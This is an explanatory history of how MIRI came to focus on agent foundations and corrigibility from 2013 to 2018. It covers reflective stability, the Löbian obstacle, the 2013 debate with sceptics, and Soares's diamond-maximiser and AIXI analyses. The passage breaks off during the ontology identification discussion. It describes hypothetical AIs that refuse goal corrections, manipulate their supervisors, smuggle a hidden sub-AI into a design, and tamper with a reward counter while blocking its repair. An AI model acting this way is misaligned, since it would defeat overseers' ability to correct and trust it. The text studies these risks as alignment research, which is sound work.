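# Why MIRI made agent foundations and corrigibility its central alignment problems, 2013 to 2018

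## What was MIRI, and what did it think was hard before 2013?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Between 2013 and 2018 it concentrated on AI alignment, the problem of building such systems so that they do what their makers intend. Its researchers studied the basic theory of agents, which are things that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. They asked how an agent should reason about itself, make choices and change its own code, and they called this work agent foundations, after a 2014 research agenda. They also studied corrigibility, which an agent has if it lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Both topics concern how a machine holds and pursues a goal, whatever the goal is, and MIRI had been interested in such questions for more than a decade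 before 2013.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Singularity" referred to the moment when machines that can improve themselves far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky, who wrote most of the institute's early theory, was not worried at first. In Yudkowsky (2008), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled believing that the Singularity would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". By 2001 he was writing about "Friendly AI", his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes.

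The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a charity funded by donations, and for years it ran conferences as much as it did research. It held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012 (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*), and by the end of 2012 it had published more than 30 research papers by its own count (*December 2012 Newsletter*, 2012). In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It became MIRI in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Large grants came later, and by July 2022 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given it over $14.7 million.

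### The ideas behind the early texts

Yudkowsky and his colleagues often described an AI's goals with a utility function, a tool from economics that gives every possible outcome a score. To maximise expected utility, an agent takes each possible action, multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the products. Then it picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a courier robot scores a parcel delivered on time at 10, a late one at 6 and a broken one at −50. A fast road gives it a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of breaking the parcel, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A slow road means a late delivery for certain, which scores 6, so the robot takes the slow road.

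The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. The intuition behind it is that calculating how best to achieve a goal works the same way whatever the goal is. The stock example is a highly capable machine whose goal is to make paperclips. People tend to feel that anything so clever would find paperclips stupid and move on to something better, and the reference page *Complexity of value* presents the thesis as a denial of that feeling.

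An AI that programs well enough could rewrite its own code, including the part that holds its goals. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) uses a thought experiment about Gandhi to argue that such an AI would have reason to keep the goals its makers gave it. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people to die and knows what the pill would lead him to do.

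The courier robot example shows the same argument in numbers. An engineer offers the robot an update that would make it score only speed, after which it would always take the fast road. The robot decides whether to accept using its current scores, which value a future on the fast road at 4 and a future on the slow road at 6, so it declines. It uses the new scoring rule only to predict what it would do after the update, not to judge the result.

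An agent with almost any goal has this reason to protect it. A machine with good values would therefore keep them, but a machine whose makers had set the scores wrong would have the same motive to keep the wrong scores. MIRI's later research page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, gives this as a reason why improving an AI's goals over time may be difficult.

The Gandhi example illustrates reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if, when it examines itself and could change itself, it would keep both its goals and its ways of reasoning. An agent's way of choosing can be unstable even if its goals never change. Suppose an agent keeps a promise only if doing so still benefits it when the time comes. Anyone who could read its code would refuse to deal with it, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that keeps its word. Cases like this were part of the reason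 the institute worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals.

Yudkowsky and colleagues qualified the Gandhi argument, writing that most utility functions should be stable provided the AI can correctly predict what its modifications will do. An AI could want to preserve its goals but lack the skill to do so, and a self-improving AI might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophic error. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the goals would survive all million changes only about 37% of the time.

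MIRI's researchers hoped programmers could get strong guarantees, rather than just good odds, about what an AI was trying to do, even though its plans might fail. For example, nobody could have proved that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would beat Garry Kasparov, but someone who inspected its program could have seen that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. They thought similar guarantees might be possible for an AI's goals because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic.

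A formal proof system is the natural tool for such guarantees. It consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, all exact enough for a program to check each step. The system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from it, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. A system whose only axiom is "it rained in Paris yesterday" is consistent, but it is unsound if Paris was dry. An AI that relies on proofs to decide whether to rewrite itself needs a sound system, because an unsound one could prove that new code is safe when it isn't. However, Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, limits what such a system can prove about its own soundness.

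MIRI's later work also returns repeatedly to the idea of a meta-utility function, a rule an agent uses to work out from evidence which utility function it should have. A household robot with a fixed utility function might award itself points for serving tea, and if its owner said "no, coffee", it would treat that as an obstacle. With a meta-utility function, the robot would award itself points for serving whatever drink its owner wants. It would treat the owner's words and behaviour as evidence about that, so "no, coffee" would be a reason to serve coffee.

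### Where the early texts placed the difficulty

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky recalled that when he first admitted the problem of AI morality, at about the age of twenty, he first asked what would happen if the programmers got it wrong. He then thought that a self-modifying maximiser with a constant utility function would not let anyone tamper with that function. He therefore wanted a utility function that people could correct, and that would stay correctable while the AI rewrote itself. This is very close to the problem that MIRI called corrigibility a decade later.

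Yudkowsky's first long treatment of Friendly AI, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), focused on the machine's architecture. It divided the work into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn what is right) and structure (building an AI that wants to learn it). Yudkowsky wrote that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. He thought acquisition was probably harder in absolute terms, but he expected ordinary AI research to solve it, because nobody could build a dangerously intelligent machine without solving learning in general. He thought content mattered least. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about it, so the design had to let the AI recover from them, and he called theorising about content without a theory of the other two "worse than useless".

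Yudkowsky deliberately based the argument on severe assumptions to leave a safety margin, as an engineer designs a toll bridge for far more traffic than anyone expects. He assumed that an AI would go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it would understand its own goal system and be able to alter it at will, and that the first version would have to be free of unrecoverable errors. Under those conditions, a correction mechanism that works only on a weak or ignorant machine is of little use. Someone who expects slow progress, with many chances to repair and retrain, has much less reason to put structure first.

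By 2004 Yudkowsky ranked the difficulties differently. He again listed three requirements, but he now called keeping a well-specified goal fixed through self-modification "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". Choosing something nice for the AI to do was of middling difficulty. "The hard part" was designing a framework for the goal so that the AI would not wipe out the human species by accident. In his examples, an AI that values presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward, and an AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

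That hard part could be a problem of values or of architecture, and both readings have some support. The examples look like failures of value specification, the problem of getting the right goals into a machine, since each AI faithfully pursues a goal that its programmers misjudged. The word "framework" suggests architecture, as does Yudkowsky's impatience in the same paper with arguments about what a Friendly AI should want, which he considered easy, fun and distracting. The clearest change between 2004 and MIRI's later position concerns stable self-modification. Yudkowsky had ranked it as the easiest of the three in theory, but it became one of the institute's main research problems.

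"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind: "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people we wish we were. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what a person would choose if they knew the facts. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly, and it would require more agreement to steer humanity toward a particular future than to prevent a particular harm. Where the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI was to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

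He meant this as a starting procedure, which might replace itself if people, on reflection, wanted that, and he warned that he might scrap the idea within a year. The idea was attractive because no programmer would have to write down a moral theory. Tarleton (2010) restated it for machine ethics researchers as a way to discover the goals we would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky distrusted moral lists because he thought human values had too many parts. He argued in 2004 that if someone managed to copy ten of the hundreds of human drives into a machine, it would act with total disregard for all the others. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the best-known version of this argument. It imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In the post's example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump does not understand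 English, so you select her body from a photograph and ask for outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the request without saving her.

You could forbid explosions, and then your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added rule excludes one bad outcome and leaves the others possible. You also care about her health and her state of mind, and you would sacrifice the family dog to save her but perhaps not another person. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe. He added that the amount of information in that morality is finite but not necessarily small.

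The thesis became known as the complexity of value. It does not follow from orthogonality, because even if a machine could have any goal, the right goal might still be short and easy to write down. The reference page *Complexity of value* describes the danger that an AI tuned to act well on three problems may act badly on a very different fourth, because no simple core of value connects the problems.

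The Outcome Pump example shows that short physical descriptions miss what people want. Because the Pump has no mind and cannot learn, the example leaves open how hard it would be for a learning machine to pick up the rest. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might learn human values by observing people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) was answering people who propose a simple design and declare the problem solved. He said that Friendly AI could be solved, though not simply, and recommended detailed learning of human values as the basis for further reflection. In 2023 a dispute arose over what these texts implied about the difficulty of specifying values. In a note added to the 2007 post in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the post was about what one must get an AI to want, and never about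 what a superintelligence could understand.

MIRI kept its older interest in structure alongside its concern with the complexity of value. In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed research worth starting. Under Friendly AI, they proposed that theoretical computer scientists study designs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals, and they did not mention learning values. As a toy model they cited the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. They also pointed to decision theories meant to be stable under self-modification, citing the work of Gary Drescher. Stable self-modification and decision theory both later became MIRI research topics. The paper also described the institute as "too small to carry out all the needed research".

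From 11 to 18 November 2012, before it took its new name, the institute held what MIRI (2013) later counted as its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection. The four participants were Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google, and Yudkowsky, the only one from the institute.

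## Why did MIRI turn to mathematical research in 2013?

The November 2012 workshop was an experiment, and it went better than the institute had expected. In one week, the four participants worked out the core of a probabilistic logic that partly gets around Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and his colleagues then spent part of January to March 2013 developing a new strategy, with advice from more than 20 outsiders. In April, MIRI (2013) announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

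This was a big change for an organisation that had put most of its effort into outreach since 2006, as Muehlhauser recalled in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Other groups were now doing much of the old work. The conference had gone to Singularity University, and the institute had handed its courses in clear reasoning to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were doing more to tell the public about AI risk, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute had told supporters that it had accomplished its mission "Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

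### Karnofsky's criticism

In May 2012, a year before the change, Holden Karnofsky publicly criticized the institute at length. He helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, which donors had repeatedly asked to assess the institute. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it.

Some of his complaints were about the organisation. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and published little for a staff of that size. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, someone had stolen $118,803 from it.

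Karnofsky also objected to the plan itself. Even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked a formal argument that the institute's AI had friendly goals, he put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He preferred what he called a tool, a very capable AI that would work out which action best served some aim and show people its reasoning, but would not act. Google Maps works this way when it scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. People could use such a tool to study how to build a safe agent, and the results might make all earlier theory obsolete.

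Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. The new strategy partly addressed the complaint about how staff spent their time. It did not address the objection to the plan, because Karnofsky wanted theory to wait for better tools and MIRI decided to do more theory immediately. Muehlhauser and his colleagues did not list the criticism among their reasons for the change.

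### Why mathematics

MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into philosophy problems and math problems. The philosophy problems included extrapolating human values, which was so confusing that nobody could yet state it precisely. The Löbian obstacle, which limits how far a proof-based agent can trust a successor like itself, was a math problem. MIRI hoped to turn philosophy problems into math problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done in 1948 when he gave "information" a mathematical definition.

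MIRI started with mathematics partly for practical reasons. Few people knew enough to do good strategic research on AI risk, and academics tended to ignore such research because it rested on assumptions they did not share. A mathematician could quickly understand a precisely stated problem and enjoy working on it without believing anything about superintelligence. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours of MIRI posting it.

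Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each, and they let MIRI try out researchers before hiring any. MIRI held five in 2013, with 35 researchers. Fifteen had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics, and only three held faculty posts. At the end of the year MIRI still had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. It had published little in those years, but he added that Yudkowsky had made far more progress than the published work showed.

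### Two people with different reasons

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed the strategy with three sceptics: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist there and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published a 62-page transcript, which it had edited and paraphrased for clarity and privacy.

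Yudkowsky argued that MIRI should do technical work because nobody else was dealing with the problem and he did not expect that to change. He had never had much hope of handing a set of results to a careless project thirty years later, because he thought the builders of a safe AI would have to design for safety from the start.

Muehlhauser agreed that someone had to begin, but most of his reasons were different. He had favoured strategic research until early 2013, and he changed his mind partly because he thought technical work would help answer strategic questions. For example, he wanted to know how much more work it would take to build a Friendly AI than any other kind of AI, and he thought people would find out only by trying to build one. Technical problems also attracted more capable people, who could then think about strategy too. He was starting a reading group on a draft of *Superintelligence*,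 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, and some workshop participants were joining it.

Muehlhauser also considered a wider range of approaches. In a follow-up conversation that MIRI (2014) published, he told Steinhardt that program synthesis, in which software generates code from a formal specification, might be even more useful than MIRI's work on decision theory. He imagined an AI with a small, formally verified core surrounded by unverified vision and planning modules. His model was seL4, the central part of an operating system, which engineers have formally verified although the drivers that run on top of it are ordinary software. Muehlhauser's reasons relied much less than Yudkowsky's on the picture of a self-rewriting AI, and would have held up fairly well if that picture had turned out to be wrong.

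### Each change to the code is a risk

In October Steinhardt and Amodei pressed Yudkowsky on why safety had to come in at the start. Amodei asked whether he would put a visual system into a Friendly AI if Google had built it by statistical learning, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, and nobody fully understood how it worked. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky was basically happy to. He was equally comfortable with a component that searches for proofs, because a checker can verify a proof regardless of its source.

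Yudkowsky worried about components that choose actions by trying many policies and keeping whichever worked best, and most of all about letting them choose changes to the AI's own code. Learning a new fact leaves an AI's machinery the same, but changing its code can alter that machinery, including the part that directs it towards its goal. He therefore regarded every self-modification as a potentially critical failure.

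Small risks add up over many changes, as with the AI that rewrites itself a million times in the 2010 paper. If each of 1,000 modifications has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that at least one does is 1 minus 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 63%. Keeping that chance down to 1% would require a risk of about one in 100,000 per modification, roughly a hundred times lower.

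The example assumes that each modification carries the same risk. If the AI became a better programmer, and each change were ten times safer than the one before, the total risk would never exceed about 0.11%. The example also assumes that nobody repairs the damage. If the programmers could spot a corrupted goal and restore the old version, the errors would not accumulate.

Yudkowsky also hoped to keep each self-modification from adding an independent chance of error. He wanted the AI to reason about the world with probabilities but to have something like theorem-proving at the core of its self-modification. If every change relied on a proof from the same axioms, most of the risk would lie in the axioms, and the AI would run that risk once instead of 1,000 times.

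Programs that modify themselves now exist, and engineers mostly choose the changes by testing. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes recent coding agents that edit their own code and grow a tree of versions, favouring those that score higher on programming benchmarks. This is close to the method that worried Yudkowsky. The tree makes it easier to return to an earlier version, but only if someone notices that a later one has gone wrong, and the benchmarks measure only programming skill.

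### Tests in one setting, use in another

Yudkowsky's second worry was that testing might not reveal a problem in time. He told Steinhardt that he trusted statistical guarantees to do exactly what they promised. If you draw 1,000 good items from a well-mixed barrel, the chance that the next one is bad is 1 in 1,002 by Laplace's rule of succession. The rule gives you no such assurance about a different barrel. Yudkowsky thought an AI that had become superintelligent would be like a different barrel, because its powers and options would have changed in ways that nobody could test beforehand.

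He illustrated this with an updated version of his smiley-face example from 2004, in which an AI's goal is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only get people to smile by making them happy, so its programmers watch it make people happy 10,000 times and conclude that it is safe. When it gains the ability to manufacture smiling faces directly, it pursues the same goal by covering everything with them.

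Amodei and Steinhardt found this AI very strange. Amodei said it would need a detailed model of what makes people smile, even though its programmers had given it an absurdly brittle goal. Steinhardt doubted that an AI which confused happiness with a smiley face could achieve much. Yudkowsky replied that the AI "totally understood the difference" and that the programmers had misjudged its goal from its behaviour. His reply answers the charge that the AI must be stupid, but it does not show how likely programmers are to end up with such a goal, and neither critic thought this kind of failure plausible.

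### "Reality bites back"

Steinhardt argued that an AI with the right meta-utility function, a rule for working out its goal from evidence, could correct mistakes about its goal as it corrects mistakes about the world. Its utility function would be one more thing for it to learn, and should be no more fragile than its other beliefs.

Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" when beliefs are wrong. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will see them fall down. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit so that the AI updated its beliefs in the wrong direction, it would soon stop working, or its healthy parts would detect the fault. But if 10% of its utility function changed, the other 90% could not detect the change, because a wrong goal does not cause wrong predictions.

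The household robot serves whatever drink its owner wants. Steinhardt's point holds for the robot's beliefs about what that drink is, which the owner can correct. But if a faulty update changes the rule itself, so that the robot serves whatever drink the neighbour wants, the robot can predict that its owner will complain and still have no reason under the new rule to change. A meta-utility function therefore turns part of the problem of values into a problem of belief, which evidence can correct, but it doesn't give the same protection to the rule that connects those beliefs to action.

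When Steinhardt asked whether Friendly AI was about getting the meta-utility function right, Yudkowsky said he expected that to be 10 percent of the work and "getting the rest of the AI right", so that the function would keep working throughout self-improvement, to be the other 90 percent. Later in the conversation he repeated the split but described the 90 percent more broadly, as building the AI "to an unusually rigorous standard".

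These figures were his guess about how the labour would divide. They do not imply that he found the 10 percent easy. He said in the same conversation that he had set coherent extrapolated volition aside because it was too difficult for the time being, and he called getting an AI to learn moral concepts a "very difficult, very deep problem".

### Where the sceptics pushed back

Steinhardt doubted that an AI could behave well 10,000 times and then fail completely. He said a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked would be unsafe and would also fail to function, because the world is always changing. Yudkowsky cited human brains, which evolved because they had worked in the past but go wrong in new surroundings, such as those with high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt answered that people "don't go that haywire".

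The corn syrup example supports Yudkowsky more than Steinhardt acknowledged. People in rich countries are as good at getting food as their ancestors were, and they use that ability to get far more sugar than is good for them. Their abilities still work in the new setting, but their tastes have become less useful. But the result is bad health for some people, not a catastrophe, which was Steinhardt's point.

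Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might never become dangerous because some basic misunderstanding of the world would make them fail first. Yudkowsky agreed that safety depends on competence, but said an AI could work without being safe.

Steinhardt thought a general AI's complexity was a reason to rely less on formal proof and more on statistical methods. Yudkowsky said he would accept a real 99.999% guarantee, but he did not believe Steinhardt's kind of testing could reach even 90%. As in his earlier writing, he wanted proofs about the AI itself and not about the outside world, because he thought formal logic was poorly suited to describing the world. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers combine proofs with testing and spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that a Mars rover's task is easier because there is so little around it.

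Both sides expected a general AI to reason about the world in probabilities, so they were closer than they first appeared. They still disagreed about whether the AI's core needed proofs. In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that it was not "a slam-dunk that we need to prove systems are safe".

Steinhardt also thought that companies would solve much of the meta-utility problem themselves, because people would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down. Researchers already had programs that watched an expert drive and inferred the driver's preferences, such as preferring smooth road to bumpy road, and any road to driving off it. Yudkowsky noted that the programmers had supplied those categories in advance. He would be impressed by a program that came up with the category "slippery" by itself, or by one that had never heard of video games but watched someone play *Super Mario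 Bros.* and worked out that the player wanted to survive.

Steinhardt said that forming concepts was part of being intelligent, so a capable AI would do it. Yudkowsky agreed about concepts that help with prediction, but he did not think human values were among them. An AI that wanted to manipulate people would need to know what makes them say yes, including trickery and clever phrasing, but it would have no reason to work out what they would want without their biases. Steinhardt still expected the AI to have a concept of people's actual desires, as one of perhaps a thousand concepts it used to predict them. But he and Yudkowsky agreed that nothing would connect this concept to the AI's actions, so an AI could know what people want and still not pursue it.

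Karnofsky felt that the whole discussion assumed a moment when somebody gives an AI its utility function and presses "go". He expected many opportunities for testing before then. He thought the philosophical problems were real, but because they were extremely hard, he wanted to tackle them in a future laboratory where researchers could experiment on an actual AI. Yudkowsky replied that development might go too fast for that. He also distrusted plans that relied on human supervision, since a capable AI with almost any goal would have reasons to manipulate its supervisors. He compared blocking such behaviour one case at a time to whack-a-mole.

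Much of this depended on whether people could understand what an AI was doing. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a protein facility that would cure malaria. The design would work, but it would also contain a small AI labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought people would catch this if they asked the first AI to print out its predictions with and without the extra part. Yudkowsky feared the explanation would be too hard to follow and people would go ahead anyway. He said AI researchers had always looked first for algorithms that performed well and tried to understand them afterwards. Steinhardt thought performance and understanding went together, because you have to understand a program to some extent to debug it.

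Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. MIRI's summary, which all five participants approved, lists the difficulty of transparency as an open disagreement, along with disputes about statistical methods, the smiley-face AI, the naturalness of human values and whether to wait for better tools.

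### Choosing a problem that people could work on

In Yudkowsky's account, 90 percent of the work was making an AI's goals survive self-improvement, so Steinhardt had assumed that the Löbian obstacle was a barrier MIRI had to get past. Yudkowsky said it was not, because the right theory of AI might avoid the obstacle altogether, or the obstacle might have a simple solution nobody had thought of. He valued the problem because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on" it and because it gave them a way to start thinking about agents that reason about themselves. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times before and had always taken him to mean that the obstacle was minor.

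Steinhardt was much more excited about the meta-utility problem, and he passed on a version of it from Christiano, which was how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a utility function it is supposed to have but does not know. Yudkowsky liked questions of this kind but had not managed to state one as precisely as the Löbian obstacle. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics could turn it into mathematics themselves. Yudkowsky expected MIRI would have to do 50 to 80 percent of the work on a problem before outsiders would take it up.

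MIRI's choice of problems in 2013 depended both on where Yudkowsky thought the difficulty lay and on how precisely he could state the problems. The Löbian obstacle was therefore a weak test of his wider argument. He thought it quite possible that the obstacle would prove irrelevant, but he would be more surprised if self-modification turned out to be the wrong way to think about AI. He said his jaw would drop if someone told him that an intelligence explosion was the wrong thing to worry about.

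## How did MIRI decide which problems had to come first?

In 2013 Yudkowsky favoured the Löbian obstacle mainly because he could state it precisely enough for others to work on. The next year MIRI hired two more researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who wrote a research agenda with general reasons for choosing one problem over another. Their *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) names three challenges for anyone building an AI more intelligent than people: making an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, making it cooperate while its programmers fix its design, and specifying good goals. The second matters because early versions will contain mistakes.

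Most of the agenda is about making an agent reliably pursue any goal, which Soares and Fallenstein called highly reliable agent design. This part takes up about five of the eleven pages and eight of the fifteen named problems, spread over four topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. The rest covers tolerance of human error, with about a page and three problems, and good goals, with two pages and four problems. MIRI published one supporting paper on each of these six topics.

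Soares and Fallenstein said the shares were so unequal because reliable pursuit of goals had produced the most questions that researchers could work on at the time. Their explanation was about where progress was possible, not which challenges were hardest or most important. They called a solution to learning values "vital".

### Four tests for a problem

To get onto the agenda, a problem had to be tractable, or concrete enough to make progress on immediately. It also had to be uncrowded. Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification, was crucial, but they left it out because plenty of people already worked on it. Finally, a problem had to be focused on alignment, so that solving it would help people build safe AI in particular and not just more capable AI.

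The fourth test was whether people could safely leave the problem to an AI. Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research. Computer vision could wait, because an AI with almost any goal would benefit from seeing better and so would have reason to do the work well. But if an AI had reasons to deceive its programmers, they could not safely ask it to find out how to remove those reasons.

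Some problems fail this test because people do not yet know what to ask for. Researchers who understand probability theory can tell an AI to find better approximations to the theory's rules, and can check the results. Without the theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise one's confidence in a claim, and would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one.

None of the four tests measures how much a problem contributes to the danger. The tractability test also favours problems that are already nearly mathematical, whether or not they matter most. Soares and Fallenstein defended the choice by arguing that most alignment work could not begin until someone had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, so there was little else to work on.

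### Making diamond with a computer the size of Jupiter

The four tests only narrow an existing list of problems. In *MIRI's Approach*, an essay MIRI published in July 2015, Soares, who had become its executive director the month before, explained how he produced the list. He would imagine a much easier version of the alignment challenge and ask which parts he still could not solve. He thought most people would accept the four tests. The controversial claim, in his view, was that this question finds problems worth solving whatever form future AI takes.

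Soares gave the example of a program to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. He said nobody would know how to write it, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, an internet connection, some robotic factories and laboratories, and no limits on what the machine could take apart to get the carbon.

In rough outline, the program has to do three things:

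1. Model the world, by turning what its sensors report into an internal picture of its surroundings.
2. Predict what would happen if it carried out each of various plans.
3. Rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, then carry out the plan that leads to the best one.

Soares divided open problems in AI into those that people could solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those that they could not solve even with unlimited computing power. He thought most of the field worked on the first kind, and he wanted MIRI to work on the second.

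The example also deliberately removes human values from the problem. In an online question session in June 2015, Soares described the method as pretending to "maximize diamond instead of hard-to-describe values". Arbital's reference page *Ontology identification problem* likewise explains that diamond was chosen because its definition seems crisp enough to avoid the difficulty of conveying complex values to a machine. The question of what people value therefore can't be among the problems left unsolved in the diamond example, so its absence from the resulting list isn't evidence that MIRI considered it easy or hard.

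A different simplification would produce a different list of problems. If someone already had a machine that reliably pursued any goal a programmer could write down, nearly all the remaining problems would concern values. Soares noted in his essay that other researchers started instead by asking whether reliable predictions of human behaviour would be enough to build an aligned AI.

### Why not reward the machine for making diamond?

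In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) explained why the existing mathematical theory of an ideal agent does not solve the diamond problem. The theory begins with Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal way to predict a sequence of ones and zeros. His predictor treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and discards any program that contradicts what it has seen.

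Suppose only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and predicts that the next digit is a 1, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts a 0. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this predictor into an agent called AIXI, which also takes actions and receives a numerical reward each turn as part of what it observes. AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions up to some time limit, calculates the expected total reward of each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows how to solve in principle any problem that consists of getting a high score from a sealed environment.

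Answering questions about pictures is such a problem if an indestructible box shows the pictures and scores the answers. The box has to be indestructible because the program uses its hypotheses only to predict the score and never looks inside them. If the program could break the box open, its best plan would probably be to make the box print the top score forever.

Suppose a programmer rewards AIXI with a counter that adds a point for each diamond. The factories can make 1,000 diamonds a day, or the agent can spend a day rewiring the counter to add a million points a day. Over ten days, making diamonds earns 10,000 points and tampering earns 9 million. The agent therefore tampers, makes no diamonds, and then has a reason to stop anyone from repairing the counter.

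Penalties for tampering don't remove the agent's reason to tamper. Soares expected a sufficiently capable agent to behave well while people controlled the reward, but to look for a way to take control permanently. Maximising reward produces the intended result only if doing the job is the easiest way to get the reward. The argument applies to agents that, like AIXI, choose actions by predicting reward. A program trained with rewards might end up pursuing something other than reward.

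The diamond program therefore has to score the predicted future itself, not a signal about it, so Soares wanted world-models that a program could inspect. The brute-force methods he knew of produced only opaque hypotheses, which could predict sensor readings but had no part that anyone could identify as a carbon atom.

### An agent inside its own world

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. It interacts with that world only by receiving information through one channel and sending actions through another. A real machine is a physical part of its surroundings, which can heat it, damage it or rewrite its memory. Soares used the term "naturalized induction" for the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner.

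He illustrated the difference with a game he called Heating Up. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or crack the box open and take them all, which requires a very long calculation. Long calculations produce heat, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Whether the agent should try to crack the box therefore depends on its own hardware. Hutter's framework cannot represent this game because it treats thinking as having no physical effects.

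The ideal predictor is also bigger than its world, which no real machine could be. It considers every program, and by assumption one of them is the real world. Limiting it to programs of a reasonable size makes things worse. Suppose a smaller predictor considers a thousand programs and runs each for 1,000 steps per turn. It uses a million steps per turn, so any world that contains it must use at least that many. None of the programs it considers runs for more than 1,000 steps per turn, so it assigns zero probability to every world in which it exists.

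To state naturalized induction as exactly as Solomonoff had stated his problem, someone would have to specify which possible worlds contain a given agent, how to weight them so that simpler ones count for more, and what it means to learn well. Solomonoff's predictor only has to guess the next digit, but an agent inside the world could also build a better sensor or change its surroundings to make them easier to predict. Soares had no answers. He added that an agent smaller than its world must reason about things it cannot fully compute, which connects the problem to MIRI's work on uncertainty about mathematics.

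### Where is the carbon?

Even a program with a good model of the world would still have to identify which parts of that model represent diamond. Soares called this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of basic things a description of the world refers to. Suppose the program begins with a model made of atoms, and its utility function gives a point for each carbon atom bound to four others. Later it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and then it replaces those with quantum fields, so its new model has no item called "carbon" for the utility function to count.

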